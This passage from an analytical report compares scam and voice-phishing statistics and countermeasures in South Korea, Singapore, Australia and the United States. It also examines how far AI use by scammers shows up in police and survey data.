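Emergency blocking raises the scammer's cost per call, as the first section explained. Suspending a number used to take two to three days. Suppose a number costs $5, makes 200 calls a day and is first reported at the end of day one. If the phone company takes another two and a half days to block it, the number makes 700 calls at about 0.7 cents each. If the company blocks it within ten minutes, the number makes just over 200 calls at about 2.5 cents each. Nearly all of those calls come before the first report, so faster reporting would then raise the scammer's costs more than further speeding up the blocking would. If the first report came after 20 calls instead of 200, each call would cost more than 20 cents.

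Fast blocking also leaves little time to check whether a report is right. The seven-day limit reduces the harm from a mistake, but a small business that can't make or receive calls for a week could lose a lot of customers. In its announcement, the government didn't say how many legitimate numbers phone companies had suspended.

### Whether the call detectors made a difference

The government credits the fall in cases to AI detection and number blocking together. There is some reason to doubt that the detectors started the fall, because cases had already dropped to roughly their new level before either measure took effect. Police recorded 1,226 cases in October 2025, before emergency blocking began and two months before the detectors became a standard feature. The average over the next nine months was about 1,260 a month.

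The detectors may still have kept cases from rising again or contributed to the very low figure for July. But LG Uplus and KT already offered detectors during the surge, and losses nearly doubled, probably in part because so few people used them.

Data sharing started in the same month that losses began to fall, so its timing fits better. But the 66.4 billion won in stopped transfers is only about 14% of the 481 billion won drop in losses. Sharing could have had a larger indirect effect if it helped banks close accounts that scammers would have reused.

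Crackdowns on scam operations abroad may also have reduced cases in South Korea, since closing a call centre that targets Koreans would reduce cases whether or not anyone's phone had a detector. The Korea Times lists international cooperation among the government's measures, and Myanmar's scam compounds faced a crackdown in late 2025, although satellite images later showed new ones.

Samsung's gradual rollout offers a way to separate these effects. Its detector is on by default only on phones with recent software. Police could compare how often owners of the same model fell victim before and after the update, then check whether the rate changed as much among owners whose phones never received it. Raids abroad and blocked numbers should affect both groups about equally. Neither Money Today nor The Korea Times mentions such a comparison.

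It is also unclear whether criminals moved to other kinds of fraud. The voice phishing figures exclude three kinds that worry the government: chat groups that offer fake investment tips, romance scams, and "no-show" frauds, in which a supposed customer places an order with a business and never turns up. Between 30 June and 21 August 2026, South Korea's Financial Intelligence Unit received 6,914 reports about accounts used for these scams and suspended transactions in 5,018 cases. That is about 130 reports a day, compared with an average of 41 voice phishing cases a day over the ten months. Several reports may concern the same scam, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they show that counting only voice phishing could miss a large part of the problem.

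### Singapore, where the police count every kind of scam

Singapore's figures are better for checking whether scammers simply changed methods, because they include all scams victims report to the police. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) gives five years of half-yearly totals.

| First half of | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13,576 | S$342.1 million |
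| 2023 | 22,853 | S$309.4 million |
| 2024 | 26,563 | S$522.4 million |
| 2025 | 19,644 | S$500.2 million |
| 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6 million |

Cases fell by 26.0% in the first half of 2025 and by another 14.4% a year later, while losses fell by 4.3% and then by 17.9%. Both are still higher than in 2022, before chatbots that could write a convincing email were widely known.

Phone calls account for more than half of the latest fall in cases.

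| First contact | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 3,206 | 1,631 | −49.1% |
| Social media | 5,883 | 4,488 | −23.7% |
| Messaging apps | 4,731 | 4,636 | −2.0% |
| Online shopping sites | 1,857 | 1,890 | +1.8% |

Phone scams halved over this period even though voice cloning became cheaper and better. The clearest example is the "fake friend call", in which the caller pretends to be someone the victim knows. A cloned voice should be especially useful for this, but cases fell from 1,052 to 353 and losses from S$3.0 million to S$818,000.

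Some of these scammers may have switched to impersonating friends in writing. Cases of impersonation on social media and messaging apps rose from 397 to 587, and in two thirds of them the scammer had taken over the WhatsApp account of someone the victim knew. Even if former fake friend callers were behind all 190 additional cases, these would replace only about a quarter of the 699 fake friend call cases that disappeared. A stolen account is more convincing than a cloned voice in one respect, because the message comes from the friend's real account.

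Business email fraud rose in Singapore while total scam losses fell. In this scam, someone poses as a supplier or a senior manager and gets a company to pay into the wrong account. Cases rose by 67.9% to 262, and losses nearly tripled from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. Without this category, Singapore's losses would have fallen by about 26% instead of 17.9%. AI could well have helped, because the scammer needs fluent emails that suit a particular company. But the average loss was almost S$220,000, so a few large thefts could account for much of the increase. The police don't say how many of the scammers used AI, and they mention forged sender addresses, hacked email accounts and digital manipulation together.

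Shopping scams, the most common type of scam in Singapore, don't require AI. They rose by 19.3% to 3,865 cases, 605 of which involved Pokémon trading cards. Scammers took deposits for cards they promised to deliver months later, which gave them plenty of time before anyone complained.

### What Singapore did

Singapore's measures cover most stages of a scam. Since February 2026, nobody can hold more than ten postpaid SIM cards. Over 1.3 million phone subscribers have chosen to block all calls from abroad. Government agencies send texts under a single name, "gov.sg", and the police report that no scam text has ever come from it. Banks now delay risky changes by customers, such as raising their transfer limits. Since October 2025, banks have also blocked or held payments that would drain a large balance.

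Defenders also use AI on a large scale. A government system examines more than 600,000 websites a day, and the authorities use it to disrupt over 15,000 malicious sites a month. Checking websites suits automation better than listening to calls, because the system can inspect a website before any victim visits it and without interrupting a private conversation.

Singapore has gone further than most countries in regulating online platforms. It issued its first codes of practice in June 2024 and has since ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. Scam cases on the regulated services fell by 14.1%, which the police present as evidence that such safeguards matter, but scam cases overall fell by slightly more, 14.4%. Among the regulated services, cases fell by 35.9% on Facebook and rose by 17.1% on the shopping site Carousell.

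Stricter codes followed on 17 August 2026, too late to affect these figures. They require platforms to remove advertisements promptly when there is reason to suspect a scam, and to check that advertisers of financial services are licensed. The government has proposed fines of up to S$10 million for platforms that don't comply.

Most victims still send the money themselves. The number of these cases fell by about 12%, from roughly 15,500 to 13,600. Their share of all scams rose from 78.8% to 80.8% because other scams, such as those that use stolen passwords, fell faster, by about 22%. The higher share therefore doesn't show that persuasion became more effective. This pattern would be expected if better login security works against stolen passwords but doesn't protect customers who have been persuaded to pay.

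Since July 2025, Singapore's police have had the unusual power to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who won't believe they are being scammed. They issued only 18 such orders in the first year, so they seem to treat them as a last resort. That is sensible, because a mistaken order would cut someone off from their own money.

### Australia's fewer calls and higher losses

An industry code has required Australian phone companies to block scam calls since 2020. The code later expanded to texts, and 2023 was the first full year it covered them. By 2025, reports of scams that began with a phone call were 73.7% below their 2021 level, and reports of text scams had fallen by 73.5% in two years. The phone companies' trade body gave these figures in the National Anti-Scam Centre's annual report. Total reported losses nevertheless rose by 7.8% in 2025, to A$2.18 billion.

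Part of the explanation is that about 86% of reports to Scamwatch, the centre's public reporting service, come from people who lost nothing. A fall in reports therefore mostly means that fewer people noticed a scam attempt and reported it. Losses by contact method show a different pattern.

| First contact | Change in reports, 2024 to 2025 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | −9.0% | A$107.2m | A$72.5m |
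| Text messages | −62.4% | A$14.0m | A$18.0m |
| Websites, apps and social media | +28.8% | A$130.1m | A$158.5m |

The figures for text scams are the hardest to explain. Reports fell by more than half, but losses rose by 28%, with several large losses to fake jobs and investments. Filters may be removing cheap bulk texts, which reach many people but rarely get money from them, while missing the rarer messages that start a long conversation. That would be consistent with how hard it is to classify wrong-number texts. The centre also suggests that people may be tired of reporting, and that AI may have made serious scams harder to recognise. Reports can therefore fall because defences work or because scams become more convincing.

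Losses from phone calls fell by A$34.7 million, or about a third, which looks like a real success. Losses to remote-access scams, in which a caller typically persuades the victim to hand over control of a computer, also fell by 34% across all the centre's sources. But online losses rose by A$28.4 million, about four fifths of the fall in phone losses. Scammers may have moved online as calls became harder to make, or separate groups of criminals may have grown and shrunk independently. Scamwatch handles only a small part of Australia's reported losses, so a few very large cases can also shift these figures.

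Scam payments also seem to be moving to cryptocurrency. Victims who reported to Scamwatch lost more through cryptocurrency in 2025 (A$121.3 million) than through bank transfers (A$118.1 million), which the centre calls a significant shift from 2024. Australian banks have been introducing a name check much like Britain's Confirmation of Payee, but it doesn't protect people who send cryptocurrency.

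### How solid Australia's rise is

Australia's total combines reports to Scamwatch with reports to a police cybercrime site, the financial regulator, a victim support charity and an exchange where banks pool their data. The centre removes duplicates where it can. Losses in the five largest categories fell by about 9% in 2025, from A$1.44 billion to A$1.31 billion. Losses in the remaining categories, which the centre groups as "other", rose by half to A$872 million, so total losses increased.

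Changes in how losses are counted may explain some of the increase. The financial regulator's figure rose by A$42 million after it simplified its reporting form and a group of overseas victims complained about the same business. The figure from the banks' exchange rose by A$30 million, but in 2025 the exchange stopped disclosing which banks contribute, so outsiders can't tell whether it had more members. These two sources account for nearly half of the total rise of about A$157 million.

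The Australian Bureau of Statistics runs a household survey that doesn't depend on victims reporting scams. It estimated that 2.7% of people, or about 597,000, experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. The survey counts people instead of money, and its year ended six months before that of the reported losses, but it suggests that scams became less common even though reported losses rose. Those losses remain well below the 2022 peak of A$3.1 billion.

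Two of Australia's most ambitious measures came too late to affect the 2025 figures. One, a register of the names that businesses use to send texts, was still a pilot with 71 names at the end of 2025. It was due to become compulsory on 1 July 2026. Phone companies would then label texts from unregistered names and eventually block them. Like caller authentication, the register works regardless of a message's wording, but it doesn't cover texts from ordinary numbers.

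The other measure is the Scams Prevention Framework. Parliament passed this law in February 2025 to give banks, phone companies and online platforms enforceable duties. In March 2026 the government had still not formally named the industries it would cover and was preparing their detailed codes. In 2025 Australia therefore had strict rules for calls and texts but mostly voluntary ones for online platforms, and losses shifted towards scams on those platforms.

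### How often American complaints mention AI

Of the four countries, only the United States has a national count of reported scams involving AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses from just over a million complaints. About $17.7 billion of this was lost to fraud and the rest to other internet crime. AI was mentioned in 22,364 complaints, which accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of all losses.

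| Type of crime | Total losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and false family emergencies | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Impersonating the government | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| Phishing | $216m | $10m | 4.8% |

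The FBI applies the AI label when the information in a complaint refers to AI. The label therefore misses AI scams if the victim didn't notice or mention the AI. It can also include scams that didn't use AI, for instance if a victim invested in a fake company that claimed to trade with AI. This may be part of why investment scams have the highest share. The label was new in 2025, so it can't yet show whether AI use is growing.

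The FBI's AI label may miss much of the AI use in romance scams. All the scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used it at work, but only about 2% of romance losses in the FBI's figures carry the label. The FBI says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. If all of those groups used AI at some stage, scams involving AI would account for more than a third of all reported losses, even without counting any others.

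Neither the 4% nor the one-third figure measures how much AI increased losses. Without ChatGPT, a worker who uses it to translate messages might have used an older translation program or hired a translator. Those scams involve AI, but most of the losses might have happened without it.

The longer trend isn't clear evidence that AI increased losses either. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the three years after ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. In dollars, the last two increases were the largest of the five. But the rapid growth began before scammers had chatbots, so something else must have caused it at first.

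Reported losses from voice cloning are even smaller. In its chapter on AI, the FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million, or about $1 in every $4,000 lost. Many victims probably never report these calls, but even a hundred times that amount would be much less than the losses from investment scams.

### Why victims are poor witnesses

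For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 American adults about scams in which they or someone in their household had lost money during 2025. In 12% of these scams, the respondent said that AI or a deepfake was involved, whereas only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI mention AI.

One likely reason for the gap is that Gallup asked every victim directly about AI, while the FBI relies on people to mention it. A direct question prompts people to remember a strange voice or an oddly smooth reply, but it also makes them more likely to guess. Gallup cautions that victims may find AI hard to detect.

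Victims are in effect acting as AI detectors, with their own recall and false positive rate. Let *a* be the share of scams that really used AI, *r* the share of those in which the victim noticed, and *f* the share of other scams in which the victim wrongly suspected it. The share of victims who report AI is then

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

Gallup's 12% is consistent with very different shares of scams using AI. If half of all scams used AI, and victims noticed it in 20% of those and wrongly suspected it in 4% of the rest, the result would be 12%. It would also be 12% if a tenth of scams used AI, and victims noticed it in 48% of those and wrongly suspected it in 8% of the rest. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities because nobody knows *r* or *f* for real scams.

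Victims find it hard to notice that a scammer used AI because they see only the finished message. Text that a language model translated and a worker pasted into a chat looks like any other text. Cloned voices are also hard to recognise, even for listeners who know that some of the voices will be artificial. Surveys of victims leave out people who recognised a fake voice and hung up, so the people they cover are probably those for whom the AI was hardest to notice.

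Records of scammers' activity would be more reliable. When police seize computers from a scam compound, or an AI company bans a network, investigators can check which tools the workers used on which targets. They could then match some of those targets to victims' complaints.

### Where American scams begin

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that the agency received 3 million fraud reports that year, up from 2.6 million. Scammers most often made contact by text message, but social media led to the largest losses, at more than $2.1 billion (Quartz, 2026). Reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher than in 2020 (FTC, 2026).

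People reported losing far more through Facebook alone than through either text or email scams, according to the FTC (2026). In every age group, people lost the most money through social media, except those aged 80 and over, who lost more through phone calls. Investment scams made up about $1.1 billion of the social media losses.

The National Consumers League, a nonprofit, found a similar pattern among the 1,366 complaints in its *Top Scams of 2025* (2026). Websites and other internet platforms were the first point of contact in 48% of complaints and phone calls in 26%. Its *New Report* says that the internet overtook the telephone in 2025. The complaints come from a small, self-selected group, so the exact shares mean little, but the shift from telephone to internet matches Australia's.

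Statistics on how scams begin can exaggerate scammers' shift away from the telephone. In Gallup's survey, only 15% of scams began with a phone call and 10% with a text, but calls were used at some point in 45% of scams, as were texts. Half of all scams used at least two means of communication. One woman applied for a job on LinkedIn, then heard from the scammer by email, by text and in a written interview on Microsoft Teams. Official figures might count her case as a single online scam.

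A call detector or text filter could therefore still interrupt many scams that begin on social media, provided it checks the later conversation, which is harder than blocking a stranger's first call. A platform that removes the original advertisement prevents the whole scam.

### How much goes unreported

Gallup estimates that scams cost American adults about $68 billion in 2025, more than four times what people reported to the FTC. Only 13% of the scams in its survey were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes another survey in which 15% of victims said they had told federal law enforcement.

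People report large losses more often than small ones. In Gallup's survey, 3% of scams that cost less than $125 reached the federal authorities, compared with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Official figures therefore include a larger share of the money lost than of the victims, and make the typical scam look far more expensive than it is. The average loss in the FBI's complaints was $20,699, while the median loss in Gallup's survey was $500.

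The $68 billion figure is uncertain. About 6% of the adults surveyed, roughly 300 people, said they had personally lost money. Half of the losses were between $125 and $2,000, so a few losses of tens of thousands of dollars have a large effect on the total. The estimate also counts only the costliest scam in each household, so it understates the losses of families who lost money more than once.

Under-reporting matters most when the share of victims who report changes over time. If true losses stayed the same from one year to the next but the share reported to the FBI rose from 20% to 25%, reported losses would rise by 25%, almost exactly the increase the FBI recorded in 2025. There is no evidence that reporting improved by that much, but the FBI's figures alone can't rule it out.

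The same problem could make losses appear to fall if Koreans or Singaporeans had become less willing to report scams. But to explain all of South Korea's 43% fall, the share of losses reported would have had to drop from, say, 60% to 34% in one year, during a national campaign against voice phishing. A modest change in reporting could much more easily explain Australia's 7.8% rise, or the 4.3% fall in Singapore's losses in early 2025.
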